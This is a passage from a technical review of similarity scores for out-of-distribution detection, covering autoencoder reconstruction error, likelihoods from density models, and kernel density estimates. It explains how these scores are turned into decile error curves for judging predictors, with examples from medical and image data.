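Their remedy is to train on deliberately distorted inputs as well. The training loss penalizes the network for failing to restore the original and for staying too close to the distorted version. This needs no real foreign inputs, but its guarantee covers only the kinds of distortion used in training.

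### Units and rare categories

Reconstruction error adds up squared differences, so a variable recorded in small units can dominate it, just as it can dominate a distance. Standardising the variables solves that problem but gives a "yes" on a rare yes-or-no variable a very large value. In the Dutch heart-valve data, 0.3% of patients were in a critical state before the procedure. This variable's standard deviation is √(0.003 × 0.997) = 0.055, so after standardisation a "yes" becomes (1 − 0.003)/0.055, or about 18.

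If the code leaves this variable out and the decoder returns its mean, a "yes" adds 18², or about 330, to the sum of squares. Averaged over the 15 variables, that is an error of 22. A patient whose other 14 variables are all off by two standard deviations has an error of 14 × 4/15 = 3.7. The first patient would rank as far more dissimilar because of a single "yes". If the tester had left the variable as 0 or 1, the same mistake would have added less than 0.07 to the error.

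Such a patient is rare, so the high score isn't wrong in itself, but the variable may have little effect on the predictor. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* makes this criticism of all scores computed from inputs alone. Weighting each squared difference by the variable's importance, as the dissimilarity index does, would help. The tester should at least check which variables account for most of the reconstruction error in the tenth decile. If one rare category accounts for most of it, the error curve mostly compares patients who have that category with patients who don't.

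### Scores on the autoencoder's own training data

An autoencoder usually reconstructs the cases it was trained on better than new cases of the same kind. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) therefore leaves out the training images when it scores galaxies by reconstruction error.

The bias affects a cutoff taken from the training scores, but it doesn't affect the ranking of external patients, because the autoencoder has seen none of them. Suppose the errors on the autoencoder's own training cases are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the tester sets the cutoff at their 90th percentile, 0.9. If the errors on new patients from the same hospital are 20% higher, they run from 0 to 1.2. A quarter of these patients then exceed the cutoff instead of a tenth, although nothing about the hospital has changed.

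Azizmalayeri and colleagues advise training the autoencoder on cases that were not used to fit the predictor, such as the internal test set. The two models then share no training data, but a cutoff based on the internal test set would still be too low, because the autoencoder was trained on those cases. The tester needs either to set the cutoff on a third sample that neither model was trained on, or to train several autoencoders and score each case with one that was not trained on it.

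Splitting the data also leaves each model with fewer examples from rare groups. If the training data contain 40 dialysis patients and the autoencoder gets a random fifth of the data, it will be trained on about eight of them. It may then reconstruct dialysis patients poorly even though the predictor was trained on many more.

### Why reconstruction errors don't give matching weights

Azizmalayeri and colleagues also use similarity scores to answer another question: how well would the predictor do on external patients if their case mix matched the training data? They give each external patient the weight

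w(x) = f_train(x) / f_ext(x)

where f_train is the patient's similarity to the training data and f_ext is their similarity to the external data. They recommend generative models such as autoencoders for both scores.

Reweighting is justified when w is the ratio of the two densities. If ℓ(x) is the predictor's expected error at x, the external density then cancels:

∫ p_ext(x) · [p_train(x) / p_ext(x)] · ℓ(x) dx = ∫ p_train(x) · ℓ(x) dx

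The right-hand side is the average error on the original case mix if there is no concept shift and the external data cover the same kinds of patients. With any other pair of scores, p_ext generally doesn't cancel, and the result is an average for some other population.

Suppose 80% of the training patients are young and 20% are old, while the external hospital has half of each. The predictor's error is 0.05 on the young and 0.25 on the old, so its average error is 0.15 on the external patients and would be 0.09 on the training mix. The correct weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for the young and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the old. Applying them to the external patients' errors gives an average of exactly 0.09.

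Suppose both autoencoders copy young and old patients equally well, which is quite possible when both groups are common at both hospitals. Every weight is then 1 and the estimate stays at 0.15. The tester would wrongly conclude that the predictor does badly even on the patients it was developed for.

The tester also has to convert an error, which is high for dissimilar patients, into a similarity, which should be low for them. There is no standard way to do this. For example, a patient whose error is 0.2 with the training autoencoder and 0.1 with the external one gets a weight of 0.5 if similarity is defined as 1/error, but 0.9 if it is defined as e^(−error).

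*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) says that reconstruction error should rise as the density of the training data falls, but that ordinary training leaves some regions outside the data with low error. Even a perfect ordering would not be enough to set weights, because they depend on the values of the scores and not only on their order, as deciles do. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) similarly warns against treating reconstruction error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

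Weighting also makes the autoencoder less convenient, because f_ext requires a new autoencoder for each external dataset. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how well the similarity is estimated. They used matched results to argue that poor performance at some Dutch hospitals came mostly from case mix, and that argument needs checking with weights from a density-ratio method. The objection doesn't apply to their error curves, which use only the ranking.

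### Tests on medical tables

Azizmalayeri and colleagues cite two studies of intensive-care records as evidence that autoencoders capture medical data well. The older study, by Ulmer and colleagues, used MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital, and eICU, which covers many American hospitals. It compared scores from an autoencoder and probabilistic principal component analysis (PPCA), a linear density model, with several measures of a predictor's uncertainty. It tested whether each score could detect three kinds of unfamiliar input: records with one corrupted value, patients from the other database, and patient groups left out of training.

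The autoencoder and PPCA detected the corrupted values, while most of the uncertainty measures did worse than guessing. These two methods were also the best at telling the databases apart, but they failed on nearly all the patient groups except newborns. Ulmer and colleagues suggest that the other groups were scattered among the training patients, even though many of their measurements differed on average.

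Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) ran a larger comparison in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, using eICU and MIMIC-IV, a later version of the Boston database. Here, the AUC measures how well each score separates foreign patients from familiar ones, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours.

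| Familiar data | Foreign data | Autoencoder | PPCA | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | MIMIC-IV | 0.965 | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| eICU, white patients | Other patients | 0.551 | 0.591 | 0.560 |
| eICU, over 70 | Younger patients | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.495 |
| eICU | One value × 10 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.844 |
| eICU | One value × 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.897 | 0.905 |
| MIMIC-IV | eICU | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
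| MIMIC-IV, one care unit | Other units | 0.794 | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| MIMIC-IV, over 70 | Younger patients | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.553 |

The autoencoder does well on the other database but badly on most groups from the same database. The linear method does about as well, and the autoencoder is clearly better only on the care units. These results give little support to the argument that medical data need a non-linear score.

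A low AUC matters when the similarity score misses patients on whom the predictor fails. If younger patients have much the same measurements as older ones, the score should mix them together, and the predictor may do equally well on both. Ulmer and colleagues report a case where the low AUC did matter. When the training data had no emergency admissions, the scores barely did better than guessing at picking them out. But the predictors' AUC for mortality in this group was between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with about 0.84 overall for most of the predictors. An error curve based on those scores could have spread these patients across all ten deciles.

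### Checks on a fitted autoencoder

A simple check is to add inputs known to be unlike the training data and see whether they fall in the tenth decile. The two medical studies did this by multiplying one value by 10, 100 or more, and *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) reuses the test. Results should be reported for each variable, because an average can hide the autoencoder's insensitivity to one of them.

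An autoencoder can pass this test and still have the failure shown on the line y = x. Multiplying one coordinate of (1, 1) by 100 gives (100, 1), which the linear autoencoder reconstructs as (50.5, 50.5), with an error of about 2,450. Multiplying both coordinates by 100 gives (100, 100), which it reconstructs with an error of 0. The tester should also include inputs that are extreme in several correlated variables at once, for example by shifting real patients' data outward along the main directions in which the training data vary.

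Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for inputs that are far from the training data but that the network copies well. With a two-number code, a tester can decode a grid of codes, as they did. For longer codes, they suggest an optimisation method that adjusts the input step by step. The tester can measure how far each result is from the nearest training cases and show the most distant results to a domain expert, who can judge whether they are harmless variants like the slanted 1s.

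Another check is to measure how far an input's code is from the training codes. The code for (100, 100) is 100, while the training codes run from −3 to 3, so this check catches an input that the reconstruction error misses. Bouman and Heskes note that this doesn't always work, because foreign inputs can also have codes close to those of familiar ones.

Finally, the tester can train the autoencoder several times from different random starting points. *Autoencoder-based framework for anomaly detection in stellar spectra* (2026) used ten networks and flagged only stars with large reconstruction errors across several of them. For an error curve, the tester can count how many patients stay in the tenth decile from one network to the next. If many patients move in or out, the predictor's measured error in that decile may change too, even though the predictor and the full set of patients are the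 same.

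## Likelihoods from density models as similarity scores

A density model fits a function p(x) that estimates how densely the training data are packed around an input x. The value of p at a new input is that input's likelihood, and the tester ranks inputs from highest to lowest likelihood. Likelihood seems like the natural measure of similarity because, unlike reconstruction error, it is directly linked to probability.

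A density isn't a probability, but the tester can get one by adding up the density over a region. A variable spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 has a density of 2 throughout that range, so the probability of a value between 0.1 and 0.2 is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. For inputs made of thousands of numbers, densities can be extremely large or small, so testers use their logarithms, measured in nats for natural logarithms and bits for base 2. If one input's log density is one nat higher than another's, its density is about 2.7 times as high.

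### Five kinds of density model

A kernel density estimate places a small bump, called a kernel, on every training case and adds up the bumps. For a single variable and n training cases, the formula is

p(x) = [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₙ)/h)] / (nh)

The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps. The Epanechnikov kernel, a common choice, is K(u) = 0.75(1 − u²) for u between −1 and 1, and zero elsewhere. Suppose the training patients are 60, 62 and 70 years old and h is 5 years. For a 64-year-old, the three kernels contribute 0.27, 0.63 and 0, so the density is 0.90/15 = 0.06, while for an 80-year-old the density is zero.

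A normalizing flow is a reversible neural network f that turns an input into an equally long list of numbers. Training pushes these numbers towards a standard normal distribution, whose density is p_Z. The likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term, called the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches the space around x. For example, if f doubles a single variable, p(x) is twice the normal density at 2x.

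A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses and reconstructs its input like an ordinary autoencoder, but it also gives a lower bound on log p(x). The bound is higher when the reconstruction is accurate and lower when the code is far from a standard normal distribution. An input like (100, 100) in the earlier example can get a poor score even if the VAE reconstructs it perfectly, because its code is extreme.

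A diffusion model learns to remove noise from inputs in many small steps. A tester can compute a similar lower bound on an input's likelihood from the model's errors at each noise level, or treat the steps as one continuous flow between noise and data and use the flow's likelihood.

A language model gives each word in a text a probability based on the words before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the text. Since longer texts have smaller products, testers usually report perplexity, which corrects for the number of words T:

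perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T]

If a model assigns the four words of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. Lower perplexity means the text is more likely under the model. Most models use tokens, which can be parts of words, instead of whole words.

### House numbers more likely than the training photographs

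Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether likelihood can identify inputs unlike a model's training data. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and computed its likelihoods for SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained a second Glow model on FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits).

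They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean higher likelihoods.

| Glow trained on | Training images | New images from the same collection | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

Both models gave images from a different dataset higher likelihoods than their own training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. The average house-number image therefore has a density about 2^3,300 times that of the average CIFAR-10 test image.

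The whole distribution of likelihoods had shifted, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with a VAE and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Models trained on photographs of celebrities (CelebA) or on ImageNet also gave house numbers higher likelihoods than the kind of image they were trained on. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than house numbers, as one would expect.

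The house numbers still had higher likelihoods when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input. The volume term therefore can't be the only cause, even though it produced the difference in the original model.

### Foreign inputs in the first decile

This failure can reverse the trend of an error curve. Suppose a test set contains 900 familiar images and 100 foreign ones, and the predictor's error is 0.05 on the familiar images and 0.25 on the foreign ones. The shape of the curve depends on the similarity scores that the foreign images receive.

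| Where the foreign images rank | Error in decile 1 | Error in deciles 2–9 | Error in decile 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All most dissimilar | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Spread evenly | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All most similar | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Half at each end | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The average error is 0.07 in every row. Likelihoods like those in the CIFAR-10 experiment would produce roughly the third row, and the tester would conclude that the predictor does worst on the inputs most like its training data. Discarding the tenth decile would remove 100 good predictions and keep all the bad ones.

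The fourth row can occur when some of the foreign images are very simple and the others are very complex. High error in the first decile is therefore a reason to look at those inputs before drawing conclusions about the predictor.

### High density and typical cases

One explanation is that the point of highest density can be very unlike a typical case. For a standard normal distribution with d features, the log-density is

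log p(x) = −(d/2) log 2π − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. At the centre this distance is 0, while for a random draw ‖x‖² averages d. With 1,000 features, the centre therefore has about 500 nats more log-density than a typical draw, a factor of about 10²¹⁷. Yet random draws practically never land near it. Nearly all of them are between 29 and 34 units away, because there is so much more space at that distance that it outweighs the lower density.

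Foreign inputs can fall in this nearly empty central region. Suppose their features also average 0 but have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1. Their squared distance from the centre averages 10, so their log-density is about 495 nats higher than that of the training data. The log-density of the training cases has a standard deviation of only about 22 nats, so practically every foreign input ranks as more similar to the training data than every training case does, even though the density model is perfect.

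Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a general formula for this gap. If P is the distribution of familiar inputs, Q that of foreign inputs and p_θ the fitted density, then

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q‖p_θ) − KL(P‖p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The KL divergence measures how badly p_θ fits a distribution and is zero for a perfect fit. The entropy H measures how spread out a distribution is. In the example, the poor fit to the foreign data adds 1.81 nats per feature, but their lower entropy subtracts 2.30, leaving −0.49. The foreign inputs have the higher average likelihood because their lower entropy outweighs the poor fit.

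This problem is much milder with few features. In a standard normal distribution with d features, the log-density at the centre is √(d/2) standard deviations above the average. That is about 22 standard deviations with 1,000 features, but 2.7 with 15, the number of variables in the Dutch heart-valve data.

### Densities on different scales

Density also depends on the scale on which the tester records a variable. Suppose the length of a hospital stay in weeks, x, follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Its density is e^(−x), which is 0.90 at x = 0.1 and 0.37 at x = 1, so the shorter stay ranks as more similar to the training data.

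Many analysts would take the logarithm of such a skewed variable. The density of log x is x · e^(−x), which is 0.09 for the stay of 0.1 weeks and still 0.37 for the stay of one week. The longer stay now ranks as more similar, even though the patients are the same and both densities are exactly right.

A transformation can change the order of patients by density when it stretches some parts of the scale more than others. Changing weeks to days keeps the order, since it divides every density by the same number. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a suitable transformation can produce any ranking. A transformation can also remove the ranking entirely. In the example, 1 − e^(−x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every patient has a density of 1 on that scale.

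Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, whether a case counts as abnormal should not depend on a reversible change of coordinates. A ranking by density can change when the coordinates do. It may still work well on a sensible scale, but the choice of scale is an assumption about what counts as similar, and the tester should state it. The distances described earlier require a similar choice. A simple check is to compute the error curve twice, once with skewed variables on their original scale and once with their logarithms.

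### Simple images

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compared many image collections and noticed that simpler images had higher likelihoods. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest likelihoods to images of a single colour, followed by collections of characters, digits and clothing on plain backgrounds, and gave the lowest to random noise.

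To isolate the effect, they started from random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks of pixels until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew. None of these images resembled the training photographs, so the increase can't reflect similarity in content.

They then measured each image's complexity by its file size after compression with a standard image compressor. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9. Ranking the images from smallest to largest compressed size would have given almost the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest likelihood, even though the compressor had not been fitted to the training data.

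When likelihood was used to tell foreign images from familiar ones, the AUC was 0.083 for house numbers and 0.001 for MNIST digits. Guessing would give 0.5, so the foreign images usually received higher likelihoods than the familiar ones. The AUC was around 0.6 for collections about as complex as the training photographs, such as CIFAR-100. Only noise was easy to detect, with an AUC of 1.

Perplexity could favour simple texts in the same way. If a text repeats one phrase and the model gives every repeated word a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Ordinary prose would have a much higher perplexity, even if the training data contained plenty of prose and no repetitive texts like this one. The perplexity of a model's own answer is also a doubtful guide to how similar the question was to the training data, because it measures how predictable the answer's wording was.

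### Local pixel patterns

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) examines how a flow computes these likelihoods. Flows such as Glow are made of coupling layers. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to compute a shift and a scale for the others. The likelihood is high when the layer can accurately predict the other pixels from the unchanged ones.

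In one common design, the two sets of pixels alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours, usually of nearly the same colour. A flow trained only on clothing could therefore predict the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit as well as those of a clothing image. Large areas of a single colour are especially easy to predict, which fits the high likelihoods of simple images.

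Kirichenko and colleagues tried hiding half of the image at a time, so that most hidden pixels had no visible neighbours. The first layer predicted the hidden pixels badly, but it stored information about the visible half in the hidden half, and later layers used it to predict accurately. Limiting how much information could pass through the prediction networks helped more. With this limit, a flow trained on clothing gave digits lower likelihoods than clothing, but one trained on celebrity photographs still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

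The flows could tell the collections apart when Kirichenko and colleagues trained them to give one collection high likelihoods and another low ones. But ordinary training only rewards high likelihoods on the training data, and a flow can achieve these effectively by learning patterns that nearly all images share.

### Errors in the density model

Another explanation is that the density model is wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which the best-fitting normal curve peaks at 0, although 0 is highly atypical of the data. The Mahalanobis distance had the same problem when the training patients were aged either about 5 or about 75.

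Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that such errors explain the image results better than the difference between density and typicality does. No one would expect to find a house number among images drawn from the distribution behind CIFAR-10, however many they drew. House numbers should therefore have zero density under that distribution, and a perfect model would separate the two collections completely. The typicality explanation has to assume that house numbers are possible in CIFAR-10 but extremely rare.

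A density model can do well on familiar data and still assign high likelihood to foreign data. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of foreign points, there is another density with the same values at every training case and arbitrarily high values at the foreign points. Both densities give the training data the same likelihood, so we can't use that likelihood to tell them apart.

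But a better fit does not always improve the ranking. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* starts with the normal distribution behind the Mahalanobis distance and gradually replaces its fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The distribution then fits the familiar data worse, but detection of foreign inputs steadily improves. The paper also reports that a diffusion transformer, a recent kind of diffusion model, can fail badly as a detector.

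Zhang and colleagues' argument is persuasive for collections of images that could not overlap. It is less helpful for patients, because two hospitals usually treat many of the same kinds of people. Zhang and colleagues show that when two distributions overlap, no score can separate them perfectly, and a wrong density model can separate them better than the true density. Some overlap doesn't harm an error curve, since similar patients should be in the same deciles. But with overlap, a more accurate density model won't necessarily correct the order of the other patients.

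### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

One possible repair, suggested by Nalisnick and colleagues' figures, is to subtract one model's log-likelihood from another's. The Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers 2.389 bits per dimension, while one trained on house numbers gives them 2.057. Both models predict house numbers easily, but the one trained on them does better. The subtraction removes much of the advantage that simple inputs have. It also removes the dependence on scale, because rescaling multiplies both densities at a given input by the same factor.

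This difference is the logarithm of the density ratio that a membership classifier estimates, and it has the same drawback of needing foreign data. Most fixes therefore use a substitute for the second model. Ren and colleagues (2019) used a background model trained on randomly altered training images. This model is meant to learn the background but not the content, so subtracting its log-likelihood should leave a score for the content.

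Serrà and colleagues used an image compressor instead. If L(x) is the compressed size of the image in bits per dimension, their score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/n − L(x)

where n is the number of values in the image and higher scores mean less similar inputs. Suppose a familiar photograph has 3.5 bits per dimension under the density model and 4.0 under the compressor, while a simple foreign image has 2.4 and 1.5. The scores are −0.5 and 0.9, so the foreign image now ranks as less similar.

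With Glow and the best compressor tested, this raised the AUC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950, and the AUC for digits and single-colour images to 1. It helped less when the foreign images were about as complex as the familiar ones. For CIFAR-100, the AUC rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow, but only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++.

*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) describes another measure of simplicity, the local intrinsic dimension, which Kamkari and colleagues (2024) introduced. It is roughly the number of directions in which inputs can vary around a given point. A single-colour image would have a low value. Kamkari and colleagues set one cutoff for the likelihood and another for the local dimension. These cutoffs accept or reject inputs but don't rank them, so a tester who wants deciles would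 still have to combine the two numbers into one score.

### Typicality tests

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposes checking whether an input's likelihood is close to what is usual for the model, instead of checking whether it is high. For a single input, the score is

|log p(x) − average log p|

with the average taken over familiar data. Inputs with unusually high likelihoods then count as dissimilar, just like those with unusually low ones. In the normal distribution with 1,000 features, the centre is 500 nats from the average and ranks as very dissimilar.

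But this test can't distinguish between inputs that have the same likelihood. A point with a value of 31.6 in one feature and 0 in the other 999 has ‖x‖² ≈ 1,000, so it has about the same density as a typical draw. It passes the test even though one of its values is more than 31 standard deviations from the mean.

Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Any score that reduces an input to one number fails to detect some foreign distributions, because different inputs can have the same score. Therefore, no score is best for every kind of foreign input, and a tester has to decide which kinds matter.

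*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses more information than the likelihood alone. It uses a flow to turn an input back into noise, then tests whether the resulting values look like draws from the expected distribution. In the example, 999 zeros and one very large value would clearly fail this test, even though their likelihood is ordinary.

### The repairs on the same datasets

Kim and Yoon compared several repairs using one type of flow, ResFlow, on ten pairs of image collections. The table shows the AUC for telling foreign images from familiar ones on six of those pairs. The method in the last column ranks images without a density model, using each image's highest cosine similarity to a training image in the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet.

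| Familiar images | Foreign images | Likelihood | Complexity | Typicality | Likelihood ratio | Feature similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.995 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.989 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.945 |
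| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 1.000 |

Each correction to the likelihood helps with house numbers in at least one case, but each also has an AUC below 0.5 for some other pair of datasets. When the familiar images are digits and the foreign ones are clothing, plain likelihood works very well, but both the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio rank the clothing as more familiar than the digits. A tester who applies a correction without knowing what the foreign inputs look like could therefore make a good error curve worse.

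The results also depend on the model. Plain likelihood has an AUC of 0.880 for digits under this flow, but Glow gave digits higher likelihoods than the clothing it was trained on. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* reports that its test performs very differently on the same pair of datasets when the generative model changes.

Kim and Yoon's own method adds noise to each image before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images whose features are less similar to those of the training images. It achieved an AUC of at least 0.92 on every pair. But the results were about as good when they replaced each image entirely with noise of the chosen strength. The feature similarity alone also did about as well or better, so it accounts for most of the method's success in these tests. In a separate test, they used artificial similarity values with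 an AUC of only about 0.76, and adding the likelihood raised the AUC to about 0.8.

The comparison with feature similarity isn't entirely fair to the other methods, because they didn't use a network trained on a large collection of other images. Still, a tester with such a network has little reason to start with the likelihood of raw pixels. Researchers were still working on the problem in August 2026. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that most repairs reduce the density model to one or a few numbers, and instead uses likelihoods from many parts of the model. But its method evaluates batches of inputs, so it doesn't provide the score for each input that an error curve needs.

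### Densities of learned features

Another option is to fit the density model to a network's internal features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with 1,792 features from a network trained on ImageNet. Flows fitted to the features of celebrity photographs or house numbers detected the other collections almost perfectly. A flow fitted to CIFAR-10 features detected house numbers with an AUC of 73%, which is far better than on raw pixels, but many house numbers would still rank among the familiar images. The number of features was more than half the number of pixel values, so lower dimension alone can't explain the improvement.

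*Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (2020) fits a mixture of normal distributions to a classifier's learned features and finds that misclassified inputs tend to have low likelihoods under this mixture. This link between likelihood and error is closer to what an error curve requires than success at telling two datasets apart. But the method depends on what the classifier keeps in its features, so the feature collapse described earlier can also give unfamiliar inputs high likelihoods.

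Features from a pretrained network don't guarantee good results either. Kim, Phee and Yoon fitted flows to image and text features from ADBench, a set of anomaly-detection benchmarks. The AUC was 0.953 on features from CIFAR-10 and 0.759 on features from news articles, but 0.501 on features from film reviews, which is no better than guessing. The other methods they tried did little better on the reviews, which suggests that the features contained little useful information for this task.

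### Tables with fewer variables

Most evidence of likelihoods failing comes from images. Kim, Phee and Yoon tested a flow and 13 other methods on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench. The flow had the highest average AUC, 0.858, and the next best method had 0.836. They attribute the flow's performance to the tables having fewer variables than images, and to those variables generally being less correlated than neighbouring pixels. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 variables, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The earlier results on intensive-care records, where a linear density model did about as well as an autoencoder, also suggest that likelihoods can work on medical tables.

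Kim, Phee and Yoon conclude that the counterintuitive failure is rare in tabular data, but they define failure narrowly, counting it only when enough other methods beat the flow and all of them do so by a large margin. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUC was below 0.5, so more often than not it ranked anomalies as more similar to the training data than normal cases. They did not count this as a failure because only 7 of the 13 other methods did better, one of them by just 0.0002. Their definition is reasonable for comparing methods, but the error curve would still be misleading if every available score ranked the inputs wrongly.

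They also chose each method's settings by its average AUC across the tabular datasets, and computing AUC requires knowing which cases are anomalies. A tester without that information may not do as well. The artificial inputs suggested for checking an autoencoder are useful here too, and should include a patient with every variable at its mean. If this patient ranks far above every real one, the density model is giving higher likelihoods to the centre of the data than to the regions where real patients are found.

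### Kernel densities for materials

Kernel density estimates have given encouraging results in materials science, where predictors estimate the properties of a material from a table of features. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Domain of Machine Learning Models using Kernel Density Estimates*, standardised the features of the training data, fitted a density with the Epanechnikov kernel and turned it into a dissimilarity score:

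d(x) = 1 − p(x) / (highest p at any training point)

In the example with patients aged 60, 62 and 70, the highest density at a training point is 0.092. The 64-year-old therefore has a score of 1 − 0.06/0.092 = 0.35, and the 80-year-old has a score of 1.

Kernel density estimation was chosen partly because it can handle data of any shape. If the training points form a ring, a boundary drawn around them would include the empty middle, but a kernel density with a small enough bandwidth is close to zero there. The density is also higher when more training points are close to the input.

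They tested the score on four materials datasets and one synthetic dataset, with predictors that included random forests and groups of neural networks. The test data differed from the training data to increasing degrees. Inputs with high dissimilarity scores generally had larger prediction errors and less reliable uncertainty estimates. Materials that chemists would consider unrelated to the training data also had high scores. These patterns held for most of the datasets and predictors.

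Schultz and colleagues checked the score against the predictor's error, which most of the image experiments did not do. The score is also easier to inspect than a deep density model. But the ranking depends on the bandwidth, which they set automatically, without tuning for each dataset. Like an unweighted distance, the score ignores how much each feature matters to the predictor.

Typical values of d depend on the number of features. If the training data follow a standard normal distribution with two features, a point at the typical squared distance from the centre has a score of about 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63. With ten features, it is about 1 − e^(−5) = 0.993. A score close to 1 may therefore be ordinary, and a cutoff chosen for one set of features can't simply be reused for another. Deciles avoid this problem because they use only the order of the scores.

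Ties are still a problem with these scores, as they are when counting training points within a radius. The Epanechnikov kernel is zero beyond the bandwidth, so every input with no training point within that distance has a score of exactly 1. In the example, an 80-year-old and a 100-year-old have the same score. The tester could rank the tied inputs by their distance to the nearest training point, or use a kernel that never reaches zero, such as the normal curve.

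## Dividing test data into deciles and measuring error in each

Once every test input has a similarity score, the tester can compute the error curve by sorting the inputs by score, dividing them into groups, and averaging the error in each group. It is harder to decide where to divide the groups, which measure of error to use, and how much of the curve's shape could be due to chance.

### From scores to a curve

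The tester scores each test case by its dissimilarity to the training data, ranks the cases by score, divides the ranking into ten groups and measures the error in each. The tester should also keep cases with equal scores in the same group, compute an interval for each group's error, and list each group's score range, number of cases and number of events.

A case's loss is its own error, such as its squared error. If the n_j losses in group j have mean L_j and standard deviation σ_j, an approximate 95% interval is

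L_j ± 1.96 × σ_j / √n_j

This formula assumes the cases are independent. Patients from the same hospital tend to resemble each other, so if the test data come from many hospitals, a bootstrap is safer. It repeatedly draws whole hospitals at random, with replacement, and recomputes the curve each time. Each group's interval is the range covering the middle 95% of its results.

For the materials-data curves in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024) held out random fifths of the data and also whole clusters of similar materials, to get test cases at every level of dissimilarity. They pooled the held-out predictions, sorted them by kernel density score and cut them into ten groups of nearly equal size. Where many cases had the maximum score of 1, they put the extra cases in the last group. They then divided each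 group's root mean square error by the standard deviation of the training outcomes. Always predicting the average would give a value of about 1.

Most of the splits were repeated five times, so the same material appears in the pool several times. Treating the copies as separate cases would make the intervals too narrow, by a factor of √5 (about 2.2) if the five copies of each case had identical losses. A bootstrap can avoid this by drawing each material together with all its copies.

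Grouping can also make the relation between dissimilarity and error look tidier than it is. Schultz and colleagues looked for a dissimilarity cutoff that separated good predictions from bad ones in 20 combinations of dataset and predictor. A cutoff worked perfectly for groups of cases in 16 combinations, but never for single cases. A low average error in a decile therefore doesn't guarantee a small error on every case in it.

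### Edges from the test data or the training data

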